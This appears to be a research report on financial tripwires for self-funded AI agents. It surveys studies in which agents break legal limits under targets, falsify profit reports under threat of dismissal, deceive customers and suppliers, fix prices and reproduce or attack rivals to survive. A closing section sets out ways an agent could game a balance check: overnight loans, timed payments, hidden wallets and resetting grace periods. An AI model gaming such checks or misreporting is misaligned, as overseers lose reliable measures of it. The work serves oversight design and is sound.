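Chen and colleagues then looked at trading in US stock futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey summarizes the results in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market fell towards a halt, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased. These results agree with the model, though markets tend to be more volatile in a steep fall whether or not a halt is near.

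Other evidence is more favorable to circuit breakers. The US version halts trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall, and it tripped four times in ten days in March 2020. The market did not fall as far as the next threshold, 13%, on any of those days. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after these halts, but that investors traded more and bought the worst-hit shares, which helped to steady the market. This finding covers only what happened after the halts, so trading could still have been disorderly as the market approached the threshold. However, Hui Chen told Vereckey that the data from those days showed no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market as the index neared the threshold.

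The distance between thresholds may explain some of the difference. After the first US halt, the market had to fall another six percentage points to trigger the next one, which would again have lasted only 15 minutes. In China, it had to fall only two more points for trading to close for the day. Hui Chen also recommends wider limits for markets that normally move a lot, because a tight limit there stops people from trading during ordinary price swings.

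A review by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy calls the theoretical results on circuit breakers mixed, though in most models stopping trade does harm. *Circuit breakers and market runs* describes a case in which a halt helps. Some investors sell early only because they fear that others will sell first, and a halt prevents these needless sales. But it also blocks people who need to sell, and a regulator may not be able to tell the two groups apart.

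A known limit can also attract people who expect to profit from it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, studied China's caps on how far a share may rise in a day. They found that large investors pushed shares up to the cap and sold them at a profit the next day.

### Could an agent's suppliers start a run?

Applying this to self-funded agents is an inference, but the same conditions could easily arise for them. Anyone who knows which public wallet belongs to an agent can read its balance, and the agent's floor may be public too. If reaching the floor stops the agent from paying its bills, its suppliers have a reason to demand payment early.

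Suppose an agent has $5,500 and a floor of $4,000. It owes five suppliers $800 each, due at different times over the next month, and it expects to earn $4,000 in that month. If everyone waits, it pays every bill on time and ends the month with $5,500 again. If suppliers demand immediate payment, this happens:

| Suppliers paid early | Balance | Still owed | Balance minus debts |
|---|---|---|---|
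| 0 | $5,500 | $4,000 | $1,500 |
| 1 | $4,700 | $3,200 | $1,500 |
| 2 | $3,900 (floor trips) | $2,400 | $1,500 |

After the second payment, the agent is no poorer than it was at the start and still has enough to pay everyone, but three suppliers have to wait because the floor has tripped.

Suppose a freeze would cost one supplier $80 in delay and trouble, while asking for early payment would cost it $4 in goodwill. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of a freeze is above 5%. If each of the other four suppliers has a 10% chance of asking first, the chance that at least two of them do is 5.2%, so this supplier should ask too. The others can make the same calculation, which makes a run even more likely.

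If the agent had $7,100, all four of the others would have to ask first to trigger the floor. The supplier could then reasonably wait unless it thought each of them had at least a 47% chance of asking. As with the money funds, the incentive to leave grows quickly as the balance nears the floor.

Suppliers could also insist on payment in advance, lenders could refuse to renew loans, and customers could hold back orders from an agent that might soon stop work. If these parties are agents too, they could all react within seconds. A competitor that sold services to the agent might even demand early payment to push the agent's balance below the floor.

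An agent that pays for everything in advance, as the Automaton does for its computing, has few creditors who could rush to collect their money. Suppliers would also have much less to fear from a tripwire that stopped new spending but let the agent pay existing bills on time.

### Should the threshold be secret?

If a visible floor can start a run, an overseer might hide it. Suppose suppliers know only that the floor is somewhere between $2,000 and $6,000, with every value equally likely. They can still see that the agent is working, so the floor can't be above its current balance. The table shows the chance of a freeze before a supplier gets paid, if each of the other four has a 10% chance of asking first:

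| Agent's balance | Floor known to be $4,000 | Floor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| $7,100 | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| $5,500 | 5% | 9% |
| $4,700 | 34% | 12% |

Secrecy helps the agent closest to the real floor and hurts the other two, because their suppliers can no longer be sure those agents are well above it. With these numbers, secrecy prevents no runs, because at both $5,500 and $4,700 the chance of a freeze is above 5%, the point at which a supplier is better off asking for its money.

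Some firms asked the SEC to let money market fund boards impose a gate, a temporary stop on withdrawals, whenever they thought it best, with no fixed threshold. The SEC refused because the possibility of a gate could still frighten investors, who would know even less about when to expect one.

Secrecy has other drawbacks. To be sure of staying above the hidden floor, an agent would need to keep $6,000, which is $2,000 more than the real rule requires. If the overseer froze its wallet, the agent's creditors would have no published rule to check the decision against, and they might suspect favouritism. The secret also might not last, because suppliers who had seen one agent working with $4,100 and another stopped at $3,900 would know roughly where the floor is. Hiding the floor makes it harder for an agent to keep its balance just above it, but that benefit would also fade as the secret leaked.

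The SEC chose a public rule with an outcome that is hard to predict. Prime funds for institutions must now charge a fee on withdrawals when net withdrawals exceed 5% of the fund's assets, which depends on what many investors decide to do that day. Investors could estimate a fund's liquidity ratio well from the previous day's figure, but the SEC argues that this doesn't necessarily work for withdrawals.

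That argument is probably weaker during a run, when heavy withdrawals one day can frighten more investors the next. But a fee is less alarming than a gate. Investors told fund companies that in March 2020 they had feared losing access to their cash more than paying to withdraw it.

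## How have AI agents behaved under financial limits?

People who run companies, banks and funds change their behavior as they get close to a financial limit. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether AI agents do the same. Most of their tests are simulations in which an agent manages pretend money. Some simulations set a legal limit that makes the agent's target harder to reach, while others shut down the agent's business if it runs out of money.

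### Limits that stand in the way of a target

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight language models on 828 cases in a benchmark, or standard test, called EconSafeBench. In each case, the model uses software tools to do an economic job, such as managing a fund or setting pay. For example, a hiring agent enters a monthly wage, and a program compares it with the legal minimum. About a third of the cases test numeric limits like this one, and the rest test deception, discrimination and privacy.

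The limits come from real rules. The wage floor is CNY 2,320 a month, based on the minimum wage in major Chinese cities. The position limit, which caps how much of a fund can be in one asset, follows European and Chinese fund regulations. Under a 20% limit, a $10 million fund that already holds $1.8 million of one company's shares can buy only $200,000 more.

Ling and colleagues put pressure on each limit from three sources. In some cases the user asks the agent to break the limit. In others, another character in the simulation, such as a manager or client, pushes for it. In the remaining cases nobody asks, and the agent just has a target that would be easier to reach by breaking the limit. The table compares two of these sources of pressure, and shows how often each model broke the limit when it acted:

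| Model | Position limit, return target only | Position limit, user asks | Wage floor, cost target only | Wage floor, user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 3% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 7% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
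| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 0% | 25% | 100% |

None of the eight models broke the position limit when the user asked them to. When given only a return target, GPT-5.4-mini broke it in 92% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 94%. All eight models would therefore have passed a safety test that only asked them to break the limit.

The wage floor gave the opposite result. Most models followed it when they had a cost target and broke it when the user asked them to. Ling and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the models treat a request to overload a fund as misconduct and a request for low starting pay as ordinary business. An agent that follows one limit under one kind of pressure might still break another limit.

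The rates also leave out cases in which the agent took no action. When users asked for illegally low pay, GLM-5 took no action 71% of the time, so its 57% violation rate means it committed violations in about 17% of all those cases. Across the whole benchmark, violation rates ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### When no lawful choice meets the target

Ling and colleagues also ran the agents for 30 periods in a row, letting them remember earlier periods. The target became harder every ten periods. A control run was identical except that the target never changed.

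From period 11, no trade within the position limit could meet the fund's return target. The wage target stayed within reach until period 21, when it fell to CNY 2,200 a month, below the legal minimum. These are the violation rates once each target was out of lawful reach:

| Model | Position limit, periods 11–20 | Position limit, periods 21–30 | Wage floor, periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
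| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 97% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 45% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 93% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90% | 77% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Average | 87.5% | 84.0% | 43.8% |

Before that point, no agent had broken either limit. Average violations of the position limit then rose from 0% to 87.5% in a single phase. The control runs stayed at 0% throughout, so the harder target caused the change, not the length of the run. An overseer watching for a gradual rise in violations would have had no warning from most of these models.

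GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 kept to the wage floor in every period, even though this meant missing their cost target. But GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the position limit at least 90% of the time once they couldn't lawfully meet the return target, compared with 2% each in the one-off cases. In a similar 30-period test of delivery prices, the harder target made no difference to seven of the eight models.

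A balance floor could put a self-funded agent in the same position. If its honest income can't cover its costs, it can't lawfully stay above the floor for long, so it must accept restriction or break a rule. The results suggest that many agents would break a rule, but some would not, depending on the rule.

The earlier paper *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) also tested agents under pressure to hit performance targets. The 12 models differed widely in how often they broke rules across 40 scenarios, and newer models weren't consistently safer than older ones. Models often recognized their actions as misconduct afterwards, so a lack of understanding doesn't seem to explain the violations.

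### Breaking a limit and gaming a measurement

High rates of rule-breaking don't show that agents would game a tripwire by keeping the measured balance within the permitted range. An agent that pays CNY 2,200 when the minimum is 2,320 breaks the limit openly, and its tool call records the breach. Gaming the balance takes more planning, but a model trained to follow rules may also be less likely to treat it as misconduct.

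EconSafeBench comes closer to testing for gaming in its tests of false reporting. In one scenario, a client mentions a competitor's higher return, and the agent must either match that figure or give the product's true record. When given only a performance target, the models gave a false figure in 31% to 71% of cases. When the user asked for a false figure, seven of the eight models gave one at most 2% of the time. However, these agents were misleading a client, not an overseer who could restrict them.

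Agents may also try to find out how they are being measured. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how it was scored.

All eight models in EconSafeBench have newer successors or competitors, so these rates are a poor guide to how often today's agents would break a limit. How behaviour changed when the target became unreachable is probably more useful than any model's exact score.

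### A business that starts with $500

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation from the AI safety company Andon Labs, comes closer to the situation of a self-funded agent. It gives each agent $500 and a vending machine to run. The agent emails suppliers, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. The run ends if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. In effect, the simulation has a floor at zero with a ten-day grace period.

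The early runs used models that are now long out of date, and the agents were more confused than cunning. One agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrongly believed its stock had arrived, failed to fill the machine, and then declared the business closed. When the $2 daily fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a financial crime, although it still had $476, enough to cover the fee for 238 days.

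Another agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent wrongly accused a supplier of not delivering goods and gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50. Its threats became more extreme as the daily fee used up its funds.

These agents reacted to the trouble they believed they were in, so an agent that misjudges its finances could act as if its balance were near a floor when it is still well above it.

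Backlund and Petersson also varied the fee for one small model, GPT-4o mini. At $5 a day, every run ended within 100 days. But removing the fee didn't increase sales, because the agent tended to wait for the next day instead of working. These results, from only five runs per setting, weakly suggest that running costs can keep an agent working as well as put it out of business.

### Richer agents and more misconduct

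A later version, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year and adds suppliers who cheat and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs thinks a good human strategy could make about $63,000. The instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance, so the test partly measures how far a model will go when told to put money first.

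Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of $8,017.59 in early 2026, above the previous best of $5,478.16. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Andon Labs found in the records that the agent had told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't, tried to coordinate prices with competitors, and deceived suppliers about its purchase history.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than earlier models did. The company found none of the deception or attempts to gain power over others that it had seen in those models. Opus 4.8 also earned less.

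Misconduct then returned in Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model invented a cheaper rival quote to bargain with a supplier and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It earned less than the older Opus 4.7 at every reasoning-effort setting. It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

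Claude Opus 5 set a record in July 2026, with an average of $11,181.87 when it ran its business alone, according to TechFeed. In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, it finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with $3,200. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to Vending Times. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

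Bad conduct and high earnings don't always go together. GPT-5.6 Sol narrowly won one contest while breaking far fewer agreements. In an earlier contest, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer with a faulty item and still made more money than Opus 4.7, which refunded none.

Fable 5 sometimes justified its actions on the grounds that nobody in a simulation gets hurt, and once considered not paying a refund for that reason. Agents might therefore behave better with real customers, but relying on this would be risky because an agent could mistake real customers for simulated ones.

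### Do agents misbehave most when they are short of money?

In Vending-Bench, agents that finished with many times their starting money had lied and broken agreements along the way. These results suggest that misconduct does not happen mainly near insolvency, so a balance floor may not be a good way to catch it. At the end of the average Opus 5 run, the agent had more than 22 times its opening balance, so a floor would not have tripped then.

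However, the published accounts don't give the agent's balance at the time of each act. Every agent starts with $500, so some of the lies may date from the first weeks, when the agents had little money. Checking this would require matching each act to the agent's balance that day.

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing this. Its agents choose memes (joke images) to post online and earn points called karma, which imitate upvotes. Some of the memes contain slurs, false claims about real people or calls for violence. The agents know that if they post one of these, there is a 30% chance that moderators will remove it and deduct karma.

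In one experiment, Sakib and colleagues changed one feature of the rules at a time and ran three models through the same 33 events:

| Change to the rules | Change in harmful choices (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to maximize karma aggressively | −2.0 | −12.2 to +8.2 |
| Add threatening language | −3.0 | −10.1 to +3.0 |
| Double the karma target | −1.0 | −10.2 to +8.2 |
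| Eliminate the agent if it misses the target | +9.2 | +1.0 to +17.3 |

Only the elimination rule had a detectable effect, raising the rate of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8% even when the rule was worded calmly. The true effect could be anywhere from very small to quite large, but this is the best evidence so far that a cutoff can itself make agents behave worse.

Agents that were behind did not seem to make harmful choices much more often. In a tournament among ten agents, harmful choices made up 37.2% of decisions by agents above the median karma and 37.8% of decisions by those below it. In the single-agent runs, harmful choices also didn't become steadily more common over the rounds. But an agent below the median can still be far from elimination, so the tournament comparison doesn't rule out a change in behaviour very close to that point.

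The harmful choices resemble gambling for resurrection, but they risked a large loss for little extra gain. Sakib and colleagues' payoff formula implies that the best harmful meme earned about 5,700 karma on average if it stayed up and lost about 3,800 if moderators removed it. The best harmless joke earned about 5,400 without that risk. The agents couldn't see these payoffs and may just have overestimated how well offensive jokes would do.

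Harmful choices rose by an average of 9.1 points when the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, so the agent's own survival did not have to be at stake. This fits the earlier argument that an agent can react badly to a cutoff without fearing shutdown.

Sakib and colleagues also conclude that penalties don't deter harmful choices. Agents made a harmful choice 63.3% of the time after having a post removed and 34.5% of the time after a round without a removal. But the agents that choose harmful memes most often are also the most likely to have a post removed, so much of the gap may reflect which agents received penalties rather than how they responded.

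*Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an agent that manages a company's financial files and annual reports, and learns that it will be dismissed if the company keeps losing money. The study reports that the agent works properly under normal conditions but "plays dirty" under this pressure. An agent in that job has an obvious opportunity to manipulate the results it is judged on, because it keeps the company's accounts.

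*Instrumental Choices* (2026) includes a more reassuring case. An agent running on GPT-5.5 had no computing credits left, expected to be 900 short and faced a slowdown within six hours. It needed the finance department's approval to take credits from another team. The agent cut its own services to their safe minimum, which reduced the shortfall to 500, and requested an extension that would take 72 hours to process. It left its task unfinished and did not take the other team's credits. The study presents this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often agents make that choice.

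### Overdrawn with money in another account

Financial limits can also fail when agents aren't trying to get around them. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen et al., 2026) gave 18 models ¥100,000 each to run online shops for a simulated year. A run ends in bankruptcy once the bank account has been overdrawn ten mornings in a row. Money from sales takes nine days to reach the agent's wallet on the shopping platform, and the agent then has to transfer it to the bank.

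The agents' bank accounts went below zero in 17 of the 90 runs, on a total of 177 mornings. On 66 of those mornings (37%), the agent already had enough money in its platform wallet to cover the overdraft, so a tripwire that checked only the bank balance would have raised a false alarm.

Ten of the 17 runs ended in bankruptcy. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was overdrawn on 15 mornings but survived because bankruptcy required ten overdrawn mornings in a row. An agent that understood this rule could deliberately avoid bankruptcy by borrowing enough to be above zero one morning in ten. Nothing suggests that this agent did so, and no tool showed it how many overdrawn mornings had counted toward the limit.

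Keeping large cash reserves also had a downside. Three models kept at least ¥15,000 in the bank in every run, and finished sixth, tenth and eleventh by final wealth. The two highest earners held the smallest average cash reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. At least in this simulation, a high minimum balance would therefore have restricted the most successful businesses first.

Spending limits can fail for a similar reason when several agents share one. In *EAIR* (2026), agents serving customers could each approve payments of up to $20, but together they were not supposed to pay more than $40 a quarter. Three payments of $18, for example, would each be allowed but would total $54. The agents exceeded the shared cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those every payment was within the $20 limit. The agents had access to the cap but didn't reliably check it before paying, and nothing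 in the system enforced it.

Even an agent that reads its balance correctly may not know how long its money will last. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to estimate, as they worked, how much more of their budget a task would need, and to raise an alert if they were unlikely to finish. Across five leading agents, ability at the tasks correlated only weakly with skill at these estimates (about 0.35). Training improved the agents' warnings. An agent that estimates poorly would be less able to plan around a balance floor, but also more likely to hit one by accident.

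### Real shops

In 2025, Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 as an agent with real customers in *Project Vend*, where it ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic told the agent that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The company judged that the agent came close to success but failed in some curious ways.

A newspaper later let two agents run a vending kiosk in its offices, one as shopkeeper and the other as chief executive. Futurism reports that they ruined the business by spending their initial $1,000 on a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

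*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the office experiment led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. A handful of shops can reveal ways for an agent to fail, but it is too small a sample to show how agents' balances are distributed around a floor.

### Has anyone looked for bunching?

No published test appears to have placed an AI agent under a balance tripwire and checked for bunching, where balances fall just above the floor more often than just below it. Existing tests measure whether agents break limits, harm others or go bankrupt.

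One case from EconSafeBench shows that bunching at a threshold doesn't by itself prove gaming. A company's draft plan offered new staff CNY 2,180 a month during probation. The agent, running on Qwen2.5-7B, raised this to CNY 2,320, exactly the legal minimum, and the workers would actually receive the higher pay.

To test whether agents game a minimum balance, researchers would have to set a visible minimum well above zero and give the agents some way to change the measured balance without becoming richer, such as a one-day loan, a late payment or a second wallet. Matched runs without the minimum, like the control runs in EconSafeBench, would show what the balances would otherwise have been. If more agents had balances just above the minimum when it was in place, the researchers could check whether those agents had more money after paying their debts or had only changed the measured balance.

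## How might an agent game a balance threshold?

Nobody has tested whether AI agents game a balance threshold, so predictions have to rest mostly on what companies, banks and governments have done.

### One agent, three verdicts

Suppose an agent must hold at least $1,000, and a program checks its cash every midnight. On Monday it holds $1,120 until 6 p.m., then pays a $180 server bill, which leaves $940. Customers owe it $300 and it owes suppliers $400, so its net worth (cash plus what others owe it, minus what it owes) is $840. On Tuesday it earns and spends nothing.

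The agent can also borrow $100 at 11 p.m. each night and repay it at 1 a.m. The table applies the $1,000 floor in three ways and leaves out the lender's fee:

| Measure | Monday, no loan | Monday, loan | Tuesday, no loan | Tuesday, loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at midnight | $940 (trips) | $1,040 (passes) | $940 (trips) | $1,040 (passes) |
| Average cash over the day | $1,075 (passes) | $1,079 (passes) | $940 (trips) | $948 (trips) |
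| Net worth | $840 (trips) | $840 (trips) | $840 (trips) | $840 (trips) |

The loan changes the result only if the tripwire checks cash at midnight. It raises the daily average by just a few dollars, because the agent has the money for only an hour or two a day. It doesn't change net worth, because the agent owes the $100 it is holding. If the lender charges $1 a night, an agent that borrows for thirty nights passes thirty midnight checks and loses $30 in fees.

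Other choices on Monday evening have stranger effects:

| What happens before midnight | Cash | Owed to the agent | Owed by the agent | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $940 | $300 | $400 | $840 |
| The agent pays its suppliers in full | $540 | $300 | $0 | $840 |
| Customers pay early for a 5% discount | $1,225 | $0 | $400 | $825 |
| The owner gives the agent $100 | $1,040 | $300 | $400 | $940 |

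Judged by balance, the agent that gives away $15 in discounts looks best and the one that pays its debts promptly looks worst. The owner's gift isn't gaming, because it does make the agent richer, but it doesn't show that the agent can support itself.

### Collecting early and paying late

An agent near a balance floor is likely to collect money just before the check and pay bills just after it. Companies do this too. *Are Firms as Liquid as they Appear in Annual Reports?* (Khokhar, Qiu and Rahaman, 2022) covers 11,215 companies between 1988 and 2018. On average, their cash was 20.9%, 21.4% and 22.1% of assets in the first three quarters of the financial year. It rose to 23.7% in the fourth, whose figures go into the audited annual report, and then fell back.

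Companies whose financial year ends in other months showed the same rise, so the Christmas season doesn't explain it. Growth may explain part of it, because Khokhar and colleagues divide each quarter's cash by the company's assets at the start of the year. A growing company's ratio would therefore rise during the year and drop when the next year began. But the fourth-quarter increase is more than twice as large as either earlier increase.

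The companies most likely to show the rise had sped up the cycle of paying suppliers and collecting from customers, or cut spending they could put off. The finance magazine CFO similarly describes finance departments spending the last two months of the year avoiding bills and chasing customers for payment.

The US government did something similar under an automatic trigger. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set annual limits on the federal deficit and enforced them with automatic spending cuts (Congressional Research Service, *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002*). In 1989 the Pentagon moved a payday from October 1, the first day of the new budget year, to September 29, the last working day of the old one. Together with early payments to farmers, this shifted $4 billion from the new year's deficit to the previous year's, which no longer counted. The Los Angeles Times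 (1989) reported both moves.

Since 1987 the law had contained a section on shifting sums between years, according to Budget Counsel's *Shifts From One Year to Another* (2017), but the payday was moved anyway. Congress could also raise spending after the check. The Heritage Foundation's *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester* noted that the deadline fell on October 15, two weeks into the budget year, and proposed a second check halfway through the year.

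An agent could game a balance floor in much the same way. The government moved payments out of the year because the deficit limit covered a whole year's spending. A balance floor is checked at one moment, so the agent would only have to delay payments until just after the check. If the check ran at midnight, the ledger would show receipts crowded into the hour before and payments into the hour after.

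An agent could also put off paying its bills for weeks. If the agent in the example starts buying $50 of computing a day on credit, it still has $940 in cash after ten days, but it owes $900 and its net worth has dropped to $340. Its wallet would show unusually little activity, and only the suppliers' records would show the unpaid bills getting older. This prediction applies only to agents that can get credit.

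### Loans and help from related parties

The cryptocurrency industry has a precedent for bringing in money before a check. Tether, which issues a stablecoin, told customers that it held enough ordinary currency to back every token. It hired an accounting firm to review its reserves on a date that Tether chose in advance. According to the US regulator CFTC (2021), the affiliated exchange Bitfinex transferred more than $382 million to Tether's bank account ahead of the review. The regulator also found that Tether held enough currency on only 27.6% of the days in a 26-month period. Tether would therefore probably have failed a check on a random day, but it could prepare for the one it had scheduled.

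There is less evidence for borrowing from strangers. Khokhar and colleagues found no sign that companies issued debt to raise their year-end cash. That may be because arranging a loan takes time and incurs fees, and the debt appears in the same accounts as the cash. An agent may face neither obstacle, since two programs could arrange a loan in seconds and a check that covers only the wallet would miss the debt.

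Related parties are still the more likely source of the money, as they were for Tether and for the owners who cure covenant breaches. They have a reason to help and can trust each other to return it. An owner with several agents could use the same $100 to help each in turn if their checks happened at different hours. The ledger would show a payment arriving shortly before the check, followed by one of nearly the same size back to the sender.

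### Money that the rule does not count

An agent can also change which of its funds the check counts, and counting more could keep a low balance above the floor. The CFTC found that Tether had done this too, by including unsecured debts owed to it and assets other than ordinary currency in its reserves without disclosing this.

An agent with a balance above a ceiling would want less of its money to count. Lehman used its Repo 105 deals for that purpose. US deficit rules had a similar effect in 1989, when the government was rescuing failed savings and loan associations with money borrowed by an outside agency created for the job. The deficit calculation left out the agency's borrowing but included the cash it sent to the Treasury. The Los Angeles Times reported that this phase of the bailout would therefore reduce the official 1990 deficit by about $13 billion.

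Moving funds out of the measured balance should be easier for an agent than for a company. Lehman needed lawyers and a London affiliate, whereas an agent can open a new wallet for almost nothing. The measured balance then falls while the total across all the agent's accounts stays the same, but an overseer can see this only after connecting those accounts to the agent.

An agent can also stay under a ceiling by spending. Suppose it has a $5,000 ceiling, saves $500 a month, and pays $1,500 to set up a copy of itself whenever its balance reaches $4,900. It never trips the ceiling, and over a typical year it pays for four copies. The ledger would show its balance repeatedly climbing to just below the ceiling and then dropping, while the number of servers and copies grows.

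An agent could stay under a ceiling on its cash by buying servers, which the ceiling doesn't count. Banks offer no close precedent for this. The thresholds that made them hold back growth applied to total assets, so a bank couldn't get under them by turning cash into loans.

The same pattern could easily appear without a ceiling, and Qu and colleagues expect agents to buy copies once they can afford them. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents in a simulated world gathered energy and could share it, reproduce or attack one another. They reproduced when energy was plentiful, though nobody had told them to survive or multiply.

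Even so, an agent may be more likely to game a ceiling than a floor, because making money moves its balance towards a ceiling and away from a floor. Ling and colleagues found that models broke rules most often in jobs where the goal pushed directly against a one-sided limit. Averaged over seven of their eight models, the violation rate was 35% in hiring, where the agent had to cut wages but respect a minimum, and 46% in platform pricing, where it had to raise revenue under a price cap. In the other three jobs, the rate was between 8% and 11%. The jobs differed in other ways too, so the direction of the goal may not explain the whole gap.

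### Restarting the clock

A floor with a grace period, like the overdraft rule in E-Commerce Bench, may restart its count after a single day at or above the floor. With a ten-day grace period, the agent in the example could avoid restrictions indefinitely by borrowing $60 for one night in every ten, even though its cash would average at most $946 over the ten days.

This prediction rests mostly on arithmetic. One agent in that simulation escaped bankruptcy because its count restarted, but nothing suggests it planned this. Loan contracts limit how often an owner can cure a breach, which suggests that lenders worry about repeated rescues but does not show that borrowers time them to restart a clock.

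If agents did this, their balances would rise back above the floor on the last permitted day far more often than on earlier days. Each time, a small payment from outside would raise the balance, which would soon fall below the floor again.

### Bets that usually work

An agent just below a floor might take a large risk to get back above it, and such a bet can often succeed. *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined* (2026) sets out that if an agent makes only fair bets, which neither gain nor lose money on average, its chance of multiplying its money by *r* before it goes broke is at most 1/*r*. If the floor is $1,000 and the agent has $940, *r* is 1,000/940, so its chance of getting back to the floor is at most 94%.

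In exchange for those odds, the agent accepts a 6% chance of losing everything. The bet is fair because the expected gain (94% of $60) equals the expected loss (6% of $940). But an overseer watching one such agent would most likely see an ordinary $60 profit. Only someone watching a hundred of them would see about 94 end at the floor and six end with nothing.

*How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) found that the average distressed bank does the reverse of gambling in this way. It studied US banks from 1985 to 1994 and from 2005 to 2014, and classed a bank as distressed if it was in the worst tenth both for capital and for a measure of how close it was to default. Economists have long expected failing banks to gamble, and an earlier paper by the same three economists, *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), calls this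 a commonly held view in banking research.

In the year after they became distressed, these banks cut dividends, closed branches and raised new capital. Outside a crisis, their ratio of equity to assets rose by about 0.8 percentage points. Their earnings also became steadier, and fewer of their loans were in trouble. Even banks that later failed had been shrinking, but they lost capital faster than they could replace it.

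The results are averages, so some banks may still have gambled, and the study can't show what banks would have done without supervision. Ben-David and colleagues list regulation, managers' own incentives and the value of keeping a banking licence among the forces that may hold banks back. An agent may face none of these, so the result is only weak reassurance.

Older language models have made bad bets. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each to play a slot machine that kept an average of 10% of every bet. When every bet was $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of its games. When the models could choose bets between $5 and $100, bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%. After a loss, models that chose their own bets raised the share of their balance that they staked by an average of 58%. With fixed bets,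 that share rose by 10%, only because the balance had shrunk.

In a second game, asking the models to set their own profit goal roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. Telling them to maximize their final balance made no difference. An agent just below a floor has a very clear goal, so these results are some reason to expect it to bet recklessly. But the models in the slot-machine game bet badly without a floor, so riskier betting after a loss wouldn't show that a floor had caused it. Stronger evidence would be an agent raising its stakes as its balance nears the floor and lowering them once the balance is safely above it.

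### Where would the motive come from?

Company managers also have reasons to game a number such as working capital, which is the money tied up in stock and unpaid invoices minus what the company owes suppliers. *Factors Associated with the Year-End Decline in Working Capital* found that working capital falls at year-end by more than the season would explain and then recovers. The size of the drop is linked to the targets that set managers' pay and to analysts' forecasts of cash flow.

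An agent has no salary or career, so any motive to cheat has to come from its instructions, its training or the goal it is pursuing. In *Survive at All Costs*, the motive was the threat of dismissal. The four models also knew that the company's accounts might not be checked closely. All their reports were accurate in the first two years, when the company made a profit. In the three loss-making years that followed, the share of reports showing false profits rose from 35% to 50% and then 70%. Each model had only five runs. The threat was also the same in every year, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of making a loss.

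Training may also give an agent a motive. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, some of the larger models attacked other agents more than 80% of the time when energy was extremely scarce, again without instructions to survive. Many stories in a model's training data resemble a simulated fight over food, but very few resemble a nightly balance check, so it is hard to know how far the result would carry over.

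### What is cheaper for software, and what is harder

Gaming a check takes staff time, which is one reason companies tend to do it once a quarter or once a year. If a company's year-end effort uses $20,000 of staff time, repeating it every day would cost $7.3 million a year. An agent that spent two cents of model use on each daily check would pay $7.30 a year. Frequent checks may therefore do little to deter an agent, even though they would exhaust a finance department.

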